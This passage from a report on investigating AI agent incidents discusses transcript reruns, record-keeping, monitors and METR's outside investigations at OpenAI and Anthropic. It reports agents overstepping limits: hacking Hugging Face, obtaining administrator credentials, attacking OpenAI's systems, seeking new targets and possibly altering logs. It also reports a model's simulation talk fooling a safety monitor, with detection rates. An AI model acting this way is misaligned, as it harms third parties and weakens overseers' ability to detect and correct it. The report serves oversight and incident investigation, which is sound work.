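The two results need different fixes. A clear statement of which systems are in bounds would probably have stopped Opus 4.7. Reminding Mythos 5 to stay in bounds stopped the activity 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before the model's next step, but only 40% of the time when it came three steps earlier. An instruction at the start of a run lasting many hours would probably work even less often, so an operator would need a network block.

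Resampling can also test a proposed repair. After its own target shut down, the research model had searched for other targets. When the researchers added a command for ending a broken task without penalty and reran the model from that point, it gave up within four steps every time.

The method has several weaknesses. Another model simulated the tools' replies in the longer reruns, so those replies may differ from what the real systems would have returned. The transcript up to the chosen point already contains the model's earlier misbehaviour, which makes more of it likely. Anthropic also used AI models to grade the results and couldn't check every grade, so it has more confidence in differences between conditions than in any single rate. Macar and colleagues found that editing a model's reasoning by inserting sentences it hadn't written had small and unstable effects, and they recommend rerunning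 the model until it produces the desired variation itself.

### What to save for a rerun

To make a rerun possible, the operator has to save:

- the exact model version, or a provider's commitment to keep it available
- everything the model received, including standing instructions, tool descriptions and any summary that replaced earlier text
- the settings, such as the degree of randomness and the reasoning effort
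- the version of the harness
- the tools' results, and a snapshot of the environment if the rerun has to continue with working tools

When the harness replaced part of Mythos 5's transcript with a summary late in the run, the share of answers acknowledging real-world effects rose from near zero to about 40%. A rerun from the full conversation, without that summary, could give quite different results.

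The model version is the hardest item for most operators to save, because they rent their models. Ezell and colleagues propose that developers give investigators secure access to the version involved after a serious enough incident. Even a developer may not have that version available. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal model behind most of the activity, so neither METR nor OpenAI's researchers could query it. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had broken into another company, but it prevented METR from running the tests that changed Anthropic's conclusions. Keeping a copy in an isolated environment, available only to investigators, would have contained the model and allowed those tests.

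### Logs that nobody read

Detection delay is the time between an agent's first harmful action and when somebody who can act on it discovers it. Missing records caused hardly any of the delay in the 2026 cases. An internal team at OpenAI saw the message board about 55 days before the company connected its agents with the intrusion. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Anthropic had the transcript of its January incident all along but didn't find the attack until August.

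A post-mortem should reconstruct the human response as carefully as the agent's run. For each alert, it should record the time, who saw it, what they knew and what they decided. Much of this is in chat messages and on-call notes, which companies often keep for less time than their security logs.

Automated review can shorten the delay, but the Anthropic monitor that accepted Mythos 5's talk of a simulation flagged only about 1% of the actions in that transcript. It flagged about 50% when the model's reasoning was removed, leaving only the messages, tool calls and results. But the same monitor would probably have missed the research model's attack without the reasoning, where the model wrote about the harm it was causing. Reviewing each transcript twice, with and without the reasoning, would have caught both cases.

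Records also need to last long enough for investigators to use them when an incident is discovered late. Ezell and colleagues recommend storing complete logs for an initial period, extending it if an investigation begins, and keeping logs longer for agents that can make purchases or use people's accounts. As an example of current practice, they cite Anthropic's default of keeping customers' data for 30 days. If that limit had applied to Anthropic's internal tests, the company would have deleted the January transcript long before anyone looked for it. Even the six-month minimum in the EU's AI Act could have been too short. A year seems a safer default for agents that can do lasting harm.

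Agents may also be able to alter the records before investigators copy them. By 13 July, agents had obtained administrator credentials for Artifactory, which stored the message board, but METR's copy of the board dates from 20 July. METR saw no successful edits but couldn't rule them out.

### Outside investigators

A company that investigates its own incident has the best access but also the strongest reasons to be lenient. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) organises investigations by how much access the investigator has. With black-box access, an investigator can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access includes the model's internal workings, and grey-box access is in between. METR had an unusual mixture at OpenAI, with more than a thousand unredacted transcripts but no access to the main model.

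Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of free model time. METR took no payment. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

OpenAI also set the scope of METR's investigation. It officially covered 26 June to 13 July, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for an analysis of only the last week. Both periods leave out the first message board in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its internal investigation. METR could therefore examine what the agents did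 and why, but not which controls failed or why nobody stopped the tests after the alert on 27 June. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but the published account of those failures comes from OpenAI itself.

One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the summary on the forum LessWrong, argued that a report can't be called independent if its subject can redact it and withdraw future access. METR partly concedes the point. It stands by its conclusions, but wrote that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction. The criticism of the terms is fair, but the investigation still produced findings that embarrassed OpenAI. METR's complaints about incomplete data also led the company to invite the investigators back twice and provide about a thousand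 more transcripts.

Anthropic agreed to broader terms for METR's investigation of its four incidents. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. METR wants such investigations to become routine. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has called on companies to log incidents systematically and have the most serious ones examined for what drove the behaviour and how training produced it.

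An investigator needs to examine the company's decisions as well as the training. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* treats aviation as the standard because aviation investigators almost always study the chain of organisational decisions behind a technical failure. At an AI company, the questions would include who approved a shared credential, who read an alert and who restarted the tests. An outside investigator can answer them only with access to staff and internal messages, and under terms that don't let the company exclude its own decisions from the investigation.
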